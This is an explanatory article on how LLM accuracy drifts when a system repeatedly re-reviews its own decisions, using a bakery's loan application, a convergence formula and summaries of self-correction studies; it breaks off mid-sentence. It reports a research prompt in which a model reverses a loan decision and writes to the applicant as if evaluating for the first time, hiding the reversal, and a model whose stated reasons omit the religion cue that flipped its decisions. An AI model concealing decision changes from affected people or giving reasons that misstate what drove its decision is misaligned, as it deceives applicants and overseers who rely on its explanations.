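# Error accumulation and drift when AI systems repeatedly re-evaluate their own decisions

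## What happens when a model re-evaluates its own decision

A large language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Companies now use these models to make or prepare decisions, such as whether software is ready for release, whether a payment looks fraudulent, and who gets credit. In re-evaluation, a model judges its own earlier decision again, with or without new information. This can correct a mistake, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. When a system repeats the review many times, the changes may add up to drift, in which the answer, or the probability the model assigns to it, shifts even though no new evidence justifies the change.

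Suppose a bakery asks a lender for 40,000 euros to buy a second oven. The lender requires at least 1.25 euros of free cash a year for every euro of that year's repayments. The bakery's accounts show 14,000 euros of free cash, and the repayments would be 10,000 euros a year, a ratio of 1.4. On Monday an AI system approves the loan and writes a short note of its reasons. It then re-examines the file once a day through Friday morning, and the lender pays out later that day. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, reports that loan firms have recently begun to use such agents (models that software allows to take actions as well as write).

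### The review loop

On Monday the model reads its instructions and a loan application, then writes a decision with reasons. The lender's software stores that text. On Tuesday a timer or a loan officer triggers a review, and the software puts the application, Monday's decision and Monday's reasons in the model's context (the text it reads before it writes), followed by a review prompt. In a plain set-up the model has no other memory of Monday. Some review prompts are neutral, such as this one from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023): "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." Others strongly suggest that something is wrong. The model then writes its assessment and keeps or changes the decision, and the software adds the new text to the file for Wednesday.

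Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down as a formula:

y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M( p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ )

M is the model, p is the instruction to revise, x is the original task, y₀ is the first answer, and fb₀ is the model's comments on that answer. The sign ‖ means that the software joins the texts end to end. For the bakery, x is the application and y₀ is Monday's approval. By the time the model writes Friday's decision, its context holds the application, four earlier decisions and four sets of comments on them. Madaan and colleagues kept this history so that the model could learn from past mistakes. That works if the comments identified the mistakes, but any mistaken comment also stays in the context for every later round.

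The loop also needs a rule for stopping. In Self-Refine, it ended when the model's feedback contained a stop signal, or after four rounds at most. The bakery's loop uses a cruder rule and ends when the payment goes out.

Systems that run for hours or days cannot always keep their whole history in context. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described two ways to handle this in an engineering post of March 2026. Software can summarise the earlier conversation in place, or it can start a fresh agent with an empty context and a handoff file that describes the state of the work. Both methods save space, but they also change what the system can later review. If a later agent receives the line "approved, comfortable cash flow" without the accounts, it can judge little beyond whether the line sounds sensible.

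### Where the practice came from

The method took its present form in the spring of 2023, when Self-Refine used one model to write, critique and edit its answers. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but almost all of the gain came from tasks like dialogue and constrained writing. On school mathematics, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. In the same month, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents write a lesson from a failed attempt and read it before the next one. Within the year, Huang and colleagues reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Developers kept using the method and moved part of the checking inside the answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes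 a shift from separate rounds of criticism towards models that notice and repair an error within a single response. Separate loops are still used as well. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds the Reflexion loop into a household assistant that can store three lessons, and Anthropic's coding agents assessed their own work at the end of each stage before a separate evaluator looked at it.

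### What the model has to go on

Whether a change of mind is a good sign depends on what reached the model between one look and the next.

On Tuesday, the model sees only the same accounts and its own note. Revising an answer with no outside signal about whether it was right is called intrinsic self-correction. The case for it rests on the hypothesis that recognising an error should be easier than avoiding it, just as writers catch their own slips when they proofread. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace this hypothesis through the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* But Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer did not give the correct one to begin with. One reply is that the first attempt may have been hasty, or that the task may have had many parts and the model missed some. This reply is less applicable to the bakery's file, because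 the decision depends on one ratio.

External feedback is information from outside the model that bears on correctness. Kamoi and colleagues list program runs, search results, human comments and the true answer among its sources. For the bakery, it might come from a calculator that recomputes the ratio from the ledger, or a tax record that confirms the 14,000 euros. But if the tax record was available on Tuesday, the system could have consulted it on Monday, and an improvement after the check may only show that the first decision used too little information. Kamoi and colleagues raise this problem about experiments, and it applies equally to lenders.

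A lender would most like to know whether the bakery repays, but that feedback will not exist for years. Researchers who work with past loans can supply it artificially. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) contains a prompt that gives a model its earlier loan decision and explanation, tells it that the decision was wrong, and has it diagnose the failure and decide again. Because there are only two possible decisions, telling the model that its first one was wrong also tells it which one to choose now. The model only has to find reasons for the opposite decision, and it could presumably do that just as fluently if the feedback were mistaken. The same prompt tells the model to write to the applicant as if this were the first evaluation, so the applicant would never learn that the decision had been reversed.

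A model may also review its decision as new information arrives. Suppose the bakery's landlord gives notice on Wednesday. The right answer may now be different from Monday's right answer, so a switch to "decline" doesn't show that Monday's approval was a mistake, nor does sticking with approval show that the model is reliable. A reliable model changes its assessment by as much as the news warrants. In practice, these situations overlap. On Friday morning the model may have a new bank statement, a recalculated ratio and four days of its own notes, and nobody can easily tell which of them changed the decision.

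### Why the same model answers differently twice

Some changes between Monday's decision and Tuesday's come from sampling rather than from anything in the file. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software samples, or draws, one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so two identical requests should produce identical text.

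A model often gives different outputs for the same request, even at temperature 0. In an experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the Qwen3-235B model received the same request for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and a server changes that order depending on how many users' requests it is processing together. In principle, then, a model's output can depend on how busy the server is. The company modified its code to fix the order, which made all 1,000 texts identical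 but slowed the model down, with a separate test job taking 42 seconds instead of 26. Such differences can grow further in models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

A model can word its answer differently without changing its decision, so studies that compare outputs are easy to misread. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) repeated financial tasks at temperature 0, with 16 runs per setting, and counted a single changed character as a difference. Two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, always gave identical output, while GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. Khatchadourian and Franco draw conclusions about credit decisions from these results, but none of the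 tasks involved deciding on a loan; they were questions about company filings, client summaries and database queries.

Newer experiments are more informative about verdicts. *MetaPermit* (2026) gave the model MiniMax-M2.7 50 requests for permission, 20 times each. On average, 87% of the runs agreed with the most common verdict for the request, but only 32% of the requests got the same verdict all 20 times. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that verdicts changed much less in Jev, a specialised decision model. Over five passes through a set of graded chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. In the same study, the verdicts of Luna, a language model, matched in 71 of 82 repeated judgments. The bakery's chances of a random reversal therefore depend heavily on which model the lender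 uses and, if other models behave like Jev, on how close the case is.

Wording that has nothing to do with money can also affect a loan decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and varied one detail at a time. When an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more often. The effect is small, and the model dates from 2025, but the reasons it gave should worry anyone who designs a review. In the cases where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the model called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one answer and treated the same ratio as acceptable in the other. A system that stores such reasons and re-examines them later will be checking an argument that may have had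 little to do with the outcome.

Asking a model to review its answer adds text to its input. Huang and colleagues suggest that if the first answer was already the best the model could give to the question, a request for criticism shifts it towards an answer that suits the question and the request together, even though the question itself hasn't changed.

Stability, accuracy and calibration are different properties. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the predicted events happen, so that about 90% of the loans to which it gives a 90% chance of repayment are repaid. The outcome of one loan isn't enough to judge calibration, since a borrower may default even after a sound forecast. Calibration does limit drift, though. If a model gives each loan in a group a 70% chance of repayment on Monday and a 90% chance on Thursday, with no new information in between,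 at most one of those figures can match the group's actual repayment rate.

### How the bakery's loan can go wrong

The simplest failure is to replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Monday's approval was correct under the lender's rule. On Tuesday, the model is asked for serious problems. It finds that sales dipped in February, as they do every year, and changes the decision to "decline", although the ratio is still 1.4. Such a change from one round to the next is a flip, and overall accuracy can hide many flips because those in opposite directions cancel out. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86.7% both before and after the review, although 11.2% of its answers went from right to wrong and another 11.2% from wrong to right.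 DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. Both models date from early 2025, and results on a number puzzle may not carry over to credit decisions.

New information that means very little can do similar damage. On Wednesday a café pays the bakery two days late, the bank balance is 900 euros lower than the day before, and the model declines. On Thursday the money arrives and the model approves again. This is overreaction, meaning that the model changes its decision more than the information warrants. The two errors cancel out here only because the payout was on Friday. If it had been due on Wednesday evening, the bakery would not have got its oven.

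Now suppose that Monday's approval was wrong. The 14,000 euros included a one-off insurance payment of 3,000, which the model missed, and the true ratio was 1.1. At each daily review, the model reads "comfortable cash flow" in the notes, agrees, and adds a sentence to the same effect. Its stated chance of repayment rises from 80% to 88% to 95%, although no document has been added to the file since Monday. There is some reason to expect a yes-or-no decision to persist in this way. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) ran up to five rounds of review on six models, the strongest of them Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that models choosing from a fixed list rarely corrected a wrong first choice. Free-text answers changed more often, at first for the better and then increasingly for the worse. A loan file contains both kinds of answer, so the decision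 may stay the same while the written reasons for it change.

The misread insurance payment can also affect later decisions. Lenders often divide the work, as in the consumer-loan system in *Janus* (2026), where an intake agent reduces the application to a few fields and an underwriting agent decides from those fields. If the bakery's intake agent records 14,000 euros of free cash, the next step sets an interest rate for a borrower with a ratio of 1.4, and another offers an overdraft based on the same ratio. Each calculation is correct for the figure it starts from. A review that compares Monday's note with the recorded fields will find that they agree, because both come from the same misreading. The underwriter in *Janus* also receives the original application text, after the extracted fields. The bakery's reviewer would similarly need the accounts themselves to have any chance of finding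 the 3,000 euros.

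## How repeated review changes accuracy

The effect of a review on accuracy depends on two rates. The retention rate is the probability that a correct decision is still correct after the review, and the repair rate is the probability that a wrong decision becomes correct. A lender can't know in advance whether a review will make a particular correct decision wrong, but it can estimate how many correct decisions will become wrong across many files. Suppose a lender's AI system decides 900 of 1,000 loan files correctly on Monday and reviews all of them on Tuesday. A decision counts as correct here if it follows from the lender's rule and the applicant's true accounts, since repayment takes years to observe. With a retention rate of 0.92 and a repair rate of 0.30, the system keeps 828 of its 900 correct decisions and repairs 30 of its 100 wrong ones. That leaves 858 correct decisions, 42 fewer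 than on Monday.

### The formula

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended this bookkeeping to any number of rounds. They start from the law of total probability, which obtains the chance of an event by adding up its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Before a review, an answer is either right or wrong, so:

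Accₜ = Accₜ₋₁ × CL + (1 − Accₜ₋₁) × CS

Accₜ is the accuracy after t rounds of review, and Accₜ₋₁ is the accuracy one round earlier. CL (Confidence Level) is the retention rate, and CS (Critique Score) is the repair rate. Despite their names, both are frequencies, and the same arithmetic would apply to a human reviewer.

To get from one round to many, look for the accuracy that a review leaves unchanged. Setting Accₜ equal to Accₜ₋₁ and solving gives:

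Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first formula then shows that every round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and Upp by the same factor, α = CL − CS. After t rounds, starting from an initial accuracy Acc₀:

Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ (Upp − Acc₀)

A model is normally more likely to end up right if it starts from a right answer than from a wrong one, so α lies between 0 and 1. With each round, αᵗ shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches Upp, faster when α is smaller. Accuracy rises towards Upp if it starts below it and falls towards Upp if it starts above, so Upp is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a system that starts below it.

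For the lender, Upp is 0.30 / 0.38, or about 0.79, and α is 0.62. Each review therefore removes 38% of the remaining difference between the system's accuracy and 0.79, whether accuracy started above or below that value.

| Share of decisions that are correct | Monday, first decision | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.806 |
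| Start at 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.672 | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.761 |
| Start at 0.90, retention rate of 1 | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.966 | 0.976 |

Decisions keep changing after accuracy levels off. At an accuracy of 0.79, each review reverses about 63 correct decisions and corrects about 63 wrong ones per 1,000 files, so about one applicant in eight gets a different decision each day.

### When another round helps

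A round of review raises accuracy only if accuracy is below Upp beforehand. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng express the same condition as a ratio. Another review helps only if the rate at which reviews repair wrong answers, divided by the rate at which they spoil correct ones, exceeds Acc / (1 − Acc). For the lender, this ratio is 0.30 / 0.08, or 3.75. A review therefore raises accuracy when accuracy is 0.60, where the threshold is 1.5, but lowers it when accuracy is 0.90, where the threshold is 9.

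The ratio of repair rate to spoiling rate needed to break even rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that a system with 75% accuracy needs a repair rate three times its spoiling rate, while a system with 95% accuracy needs one 19 times as high. If a system is right 95% of the time and its reviews spoil more than about 5.3% of its correct answers, review lowers its accuracy even if it repairs every error. A lender that switches to a more accurate model should therefore measure again whether reviews improve accuracy, because the new model has fewer errors to repair and more correct decisions to spoil.

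Measuring how often a review repairs wrong decisions and spoils correct ones requires the decision before and after the review for every file. Totals aren't enough. Reitich shows this with a published result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after a review. The model might have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight correct answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, so the totals are compatible with any repair rate from 0 to 100%.

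The rates also depend on the review prompt. When Yang and colleagues had Llama3-8B-Instruct review its answers to school mathematics problems with the question "Are you sure?", the limit, Upp, fell below the model's initial accuracy, and further rounds lowered accuracy. Upp therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and tasks, and a lender that rewrites its review prompt needs to measure the rates again.

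### What a perfect verifier changes

A perfect verifier is a check that always identifies correctly whether an answer is right. With one in place, the system can leave every correct answer alone, so the retention rate is 1 and the formula becomes:

Accₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ (1 − Acc₀)

Accuracy can now only rise, and it approaches 100% as long as the repair rate is above zero. In the last row of the table, the lender has 976 correct decisions by Friday instead of 806, with no change in its ability to repair errors. Yang and colleagues imitated such a verifier by ending the review of a question as soon as the model got it right, and accuracy rose above the limit that had held for ordinary self-review.

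Some of this improvement comes from repeated guessing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told only whether their first answer to a four-choice question was wrong. A model told it was wrong can guess among the remaining three answers and be right a third of the time without understanding its mistake. Even so, the five models gained only 1.1 (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 (GPT-4o) percentage points over ordinary self-review.

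The formula also assumes that a model's chance of making a repair stays the same however often it has failed before. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models up to eight revisions to meet conditions that software can check exactly, such as a precise word count, and after each attempt the software reported every remaining fault. The loop stopped at the first success, so a later revision could not undo it. Across three types of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in an average of 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, GLM-5.2 in 75.7% and the small Qwen3 1.7B in only 17.4%.

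Many of the failed runs were stuck rather than progressing slowly. Depending on the type of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of a text that the software had already rejected. A model stuck on one wrong answer has a repair rate close to zero on that task, whatever its average over all tasks. Eight rounds may also be too few for a slow model to get close to 100%.

### How well the formula predicts

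Yang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama3-8B-Instruct, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, reading and general knowledge. For each combination of model and dataset, they estimated the initial accuracy, the retention rate and the repair rate from a single round of review. They used these estimates to calculate the whole accuracy curve and compared it with the measured accuracy over five rounds. They sampled five responses to every question to reduce noise.

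The calculated and measured curves lay close together. In a further test, the researchers forced Llama3-8B-Instruct to start from accuracies of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and it ended up at about the same accuracy each time, as the formula implies. These results are good support for a formula with three inputs. However, the researchers ran only some of the 64 possible combinations because of the cost, and they judged the fit by looking at plotted curves. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

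The set-up also suited the formula because the review prompt repeated the question and the model saw only its latest answer. The bakery's system, by contrast, reads every earlier decision and all the notes.

### The same arithmetic for a single question

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, apply the idea to one question at a time. They treat repeated review as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. There are two states, correct and incorrect. A review moves an incorrect answer to correct with probability p_IC and a correct answer to incorrect with probability p_CI. After many rounds, the probability that the answer is correct settles at:

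π_C = p_IC / (p_IC + p_CI)

This is the same as Upp, because p_IC is the repair rate for that question and p_CI is 1 minus its retention rate. If a review is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right answer wrong, π_C is above one half. A system can then find the right answer by running many separate chains on the same question and taking the majority answer, even if each chain often ends up wrong.

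This condition is much easier to meet than the lender's break-even rule. The lender's reviews meet it comfortably, with 0.30 against 0.08, yet they lower accuracy from 0.90. The difference comes from the starting accuracy, because Liu and colleagues were interested in questions that a model almost always gets wrong, where even 60% long-run accuracy would be a large improvement.

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model failed nine of them even with a majority vote over 128 attempts. For each of these nine, the researchers ran 64 chains in parallel, with up to 80 rounds of checking and rewriting, and took a vote over the answers from the last ten rounds. This solved five of the nine. One was a geometry problem that the model had got wrong in all 128 plain attempts. After the reviews,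 about 25% of its answers to that problem were right, and the right answer won the vote because the wrong ones were scattered over many numbers.

When a lender decides whether to approve or decline a loan, there is only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it. The correct decision therefore needs more than half the votes to win.

### Where the assumptions fail

The average repair rate can fall from one review to the next even when no file becomes harder to correct. Suppose 50 of the lender's 100 wrong decisions on Monday contain an arithmetic slip, which a review repairs 55% of the time, and the other 50 rest on a misread account, which a review repairs 5% of the time. Tuesday's review repairs 30% of the errors, as in the worked example. Because most of the errors it repairs are arithmetic slips, misread accounts make up a larger share of those that remain, and the repair rate falls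 to 21% on Wednesday and 14% on Thursday.

Real models seem to behave something like this. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round and hardly any more after that, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model reached 68% and 61% by the third. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and the paper's explanation is that a second look catches slips more easily than flawed reasoning. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which covers program repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates over several rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Constant rates are probably a fair approximation for some models and tasks, but a lender would have to check this for its own.

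Average rates also predict less accurately when the mix of incoming cases changes. Reitich measured both rates for small open models on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, then used them to predict results on new problems. When the mix of levels stayed the same, predictions from a single pair of rates for all problems were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the new set contained only one level, the error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Similarly, rates that a lender measures in a year of established shops may be a poor guide to a year with many start-ups.

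The formula also assumes that only the latest answer affects the next one. By Friday's review, one file may contain four approvals in a row, and another two declines followed by two approvals. The latest answer in both is "approve", so the formula gives them the same chance of a flip, even though the model's input is quite different in each case.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether earlier rounds affect the next answer. They took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat itself, kept the current text and the fault report the same, and deleted the earlier dialogue. At the next step, Llama stopped repeating itself 42 percentage points more often and GLM 49 points more often. The next answer therefore depends on the earlier dialogue as well as the latest answer. But final success rose by only 11 points for Llama and 5 for GLM, and most runs still failed. With other models and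 tasks, the same deletion sometimes made models less likely to stop repeating themselves, in one case by 61 points.

Extra text in the context can also lower the retention rate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the context held only the task and the program, and 100 when the context also held material on the task written by another model. The retention rate fell from 0.92 to 0.72. The experiment didn't measure repairs, but if the repair rate stayed at the lender's 0.30, the limit would fall from 0.79 to 0.52.

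A loop that keeps its full history adds text in every round, so its rates may shift every day and its accuracy may not approach a fixed limit. Averaging also becomes less reliable, because files that looked alike on Monday build up different histories. For a system like the bakery's, the formula works best for predicting the next round from freshly measured rates, and a forecast made on Monday for Friday is much less reliable.

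### When to stop

If the rates do stay constant, no number of rounds is the best for accuracy. When the first review helps, every later one helps too, only less, and when the first one hurts, so do all the others. The reason to stop is therefore cost. The gain in round t is:

(1 − α) × αᵗ⁻¹ × (Upp − Acc₀)

For the system that starts at 0.60, the four reviews raise accuracy by 7.2, 4.5, 2.8 and 1.7 percentage points. A lender that requires each review to add at least 2 points would stop after the third.

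Some errors may also do more harm than others. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) includes a weight for this in a formula for the value of a review, although the experiments give repairs and spoiled answers equal weight. If spoiling a correct decision does three times as much harm as a repair does good, even the system at 0.60 should not review. Its first review repairs 120 decisions and spoils 48, and it would take 144 repairs to offset that harm.

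A more selective approach is to decide for each answer whether to review it. Zhang trained gates to make this decision for 29 open-weight models, using signals available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Results varied widely. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no reading questions, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the gate eliminated the entire gain. Zhang also tested a selector that chose between always reviewing, never reviewing and using the gate. Its choice was less accurate than the first answers in 10 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang calls the results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on examples unseen in training.

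Many loops stop when the model approves its own answer. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang used a strict version with leading commercial models, in which five approvals in a row end the loop with success and ten rejections in a row end it with failure. Liu and colleagues later tried this rule with their small model on the nine hard AIME problems. The model solved two problems under the rule and five when the chains continued regardless. Some runs under the rule hit the rejection limit too early, and others ended with a wrong solution approved.

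Five approvals in a row offer less protection than they seem to, because a model that passes a wrong solution 80% of the time will pass it five times in a row 33% of the time, if the checks are independent. Liu and colleagues prove that when the chance of five wrong approvals in a row is at least as high as the chance of a repair after a rejection, a run that begins with a wrong solution ends with a correct one at most half the time, even without the rule for giving up. The lender's repair rate is 30%, which is below 33%, so this limit applies.

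Repetition is another possible signal. Among the runs that Jiang and colleagues found unresolved after four revisions, the odds of later success for those with only repeated texts were about 5% of the odds for those without repetition. This is an association, so repetition may not cause the failure, but it's a sensible point at which to try something else. Repetition is a useful signal here only because the software kept rejecting the text. Five identical approvals of the bakery's loan could equally be correct. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a proposal that borrows criteria from control engineering, has the same problem because it ends the loop when the answer has stabilised, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

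### Voting over independent attempts

The lender could instead have the model decide the case five times from the original application, each time with an empty context, and take the majority decision. This uses five decisions per file, the same number as Monday's decision and its four reviews. If each attempt has a 0.90 chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the reviewed decisions on Friday. Review can be more accurate when the system is weaker. If the chance is 0.60, the reviewed decisions are right 76.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the majority.

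A model's repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent. Voting moves each file towards the answer that the model gives most often, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it isn't. If the model gets the same 100 of 1,000 files wrong every time, voting leaves accuracy at 0.90. In an experiment by Reitich, Llama 3.2 made four attempts at each of 200 school mathematics problems. All four attempts gave the same answer on 91 problems, and that answer was wrong on three of them. The first answer was wrong and a later one right on only 28 problems, so choosing among the four answers could have corrected at most 28 first answers.

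How the lender combines the attempts also affects accuracy. In the same experiment, a second model, Qwen 2.5, chose among the four answers and picked the first one listed 79% of the time. After the answers were shuffled, it still picked the first one 67.5% of the time. Counting votes with software avoids this bias. Each attempt should also be made without seeing the others. When Llama 3.2 read solutions by Mistral, a model that did much worse on the same arithmetic problems, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

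It is unclear from the evidence whether review or voting works better for the same money. The AIME experiment combined them, and review helped where voting alone had not, since a vote over 128 plain attempts had failed on all nine problems. But the reviewed chains used far more computation, about 10 million tokens for the geometry problem alone. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports that over as many as five passes, almost all the new information came with the first revision, whether a model revised its own answer, combined several of its own answers or worked with another model.

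The majority result of five fresh readings on Monday would probably correct a stray "decline" prompted by the bakery's usual dip in February sales, but it wouldn't help if the system counted the 3,000-euro insurance payment as ordinary income in all five.

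## What tests of self-correction have found

Early tests of self-correction mostly measured whether judges preferred the revised text, and by that measure review worked very well. Madaan and colleagues had people or GPT-4 compare first drafts with revised ones. When GPT-4 wrote dialogue replies, the judges chose the revised reply 74.6% of the time and the first reply 25.4%, which the paper reports as a gain of 49.2 percentage points. But two equally good replies would each be chosen 50% of the time, so the revised replies were about 25 points above an even split. A reply can also lose such a comparison and still be acceptable, so these results are weak evidence of how often review corrects a mistake.

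On school mathematics problems, which have definite right answers, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT gained as little as GPT-4, with changes of 0 and 0.2 points respectively. The models were weak at criticizing their own work. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT said that everything in its solution looked good, because one wrong operation is easy to miss in reasoning that otherwise looks consistent. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

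Specific comments helped more than general ones. In one task, ChatGPT rewrote a text to express the opposite opinion. It scored 43.2 when its comments identified particular phrases to change, 31.2 when they were general, and 0 when it revised without comments.

Some of the early gains also came from weak first prompts. In another task, the model had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, and review raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and the original review lowered the score to 75.1%. Similarly, if a lender's prompt tells the model to exclude one-off income on Tuesday but not on Monday, an improvement on Tuesday only shows that Monday's instructions were incomplete.

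### When the answer key decides when to stop

Before Huang and colleagues' study, several researchers had reported that review improved reasoning as well. In those earlier experiments, software compared each answer with the answer key, which researchers call an oracle label when it is used this way, and ended the loop as soon as the two matched. The model therefore had no chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

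Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without an answer key. They used the summer 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and had the models review each answer at most twice.

| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
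| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions, which are multiple choice, falls the most. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often sound relevant, so asking the model to criticise its answer can push it towards one of them. Using the answer key also raises the scores in the middle column above what any deployed system could achieve, because a lender using the model would not already have the right answers.

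The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the model. Huang and colleagues tested three wordings of the review prompt on 200 mathematics problems. After two reviews, Llama-2's accuracy had fallen from 62% by 20.5 to 31.5 percentage points, depending on the wording. GPT-4 Turbo's had fallen by 0.5 to 1.5 points, or one to three problems, which is too little to show that review harmed it.

The study also compared methods that used the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other's answers for two rounds, producing nine responses, reached 83.0% accuracy on school mathematics. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Earlier work had credited debate with large gains over a single answer, but majority voting explains those gains at least as well.

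### Reviews that criticise correct answers

Later work has looked more closely at how reviews spoil correct answers. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave models about 1,000 text-only problems from college textbooks on materials science, such as finding the minimum strength of a steel for a spring. They tested review on five non-thinking models, which don't write a long chain of reasoning before they answer: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Llama-4-Maverick. Each model solved the problem, looked for faults in its solution, and then revised it.

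Across the five models, the reviews turned 342 correct answers wrong and 233 wrong answers correct, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points in accuracy. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had criticised the solution for a nonexistent fault and then changed it. Needless changes to rounding or precision caused another 8.7%, and new calculation errors 6.9%. The models' average accuracy was about 67%, so the reviews ruined roughly one in ten correct answers and corrected one in seven wrong ones. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were unchanged.

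The net loss was 2.6 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones, as expected from the two rates. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a solution in this field takes nearly the same knowledge and care as solving the problem. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem will also lack the knowledge to check its solution.

The answer format can also affect how much self-correction helps. Rahmani and colleagues asked the same questions in multiple-choice and free-text form, some about whom a pronoun referred to and others about common misconceptions. Free-text answers improved mainly in the first one or two reviews, while multiple-choice answers barely changed. The paper's explanation is that a model with a fixed list can only move probability between the options, and a few sentences of reasoning seldom raise the right option enough if it starts with a low probability.

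A short list of options, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan, doesn't by itself protect a correct decision. The common-sense questions that Huang and colleagues used had fixed options, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on them fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Rahmani and colleagues used deliberately simple prompts that encouraged the model to refine its answer. The difference between the two studies' results is probably due partly to the prompts and partly to the models.

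### Errors that a model misses in its own text

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. For example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, this answer is in the user's message. In the other, it is in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

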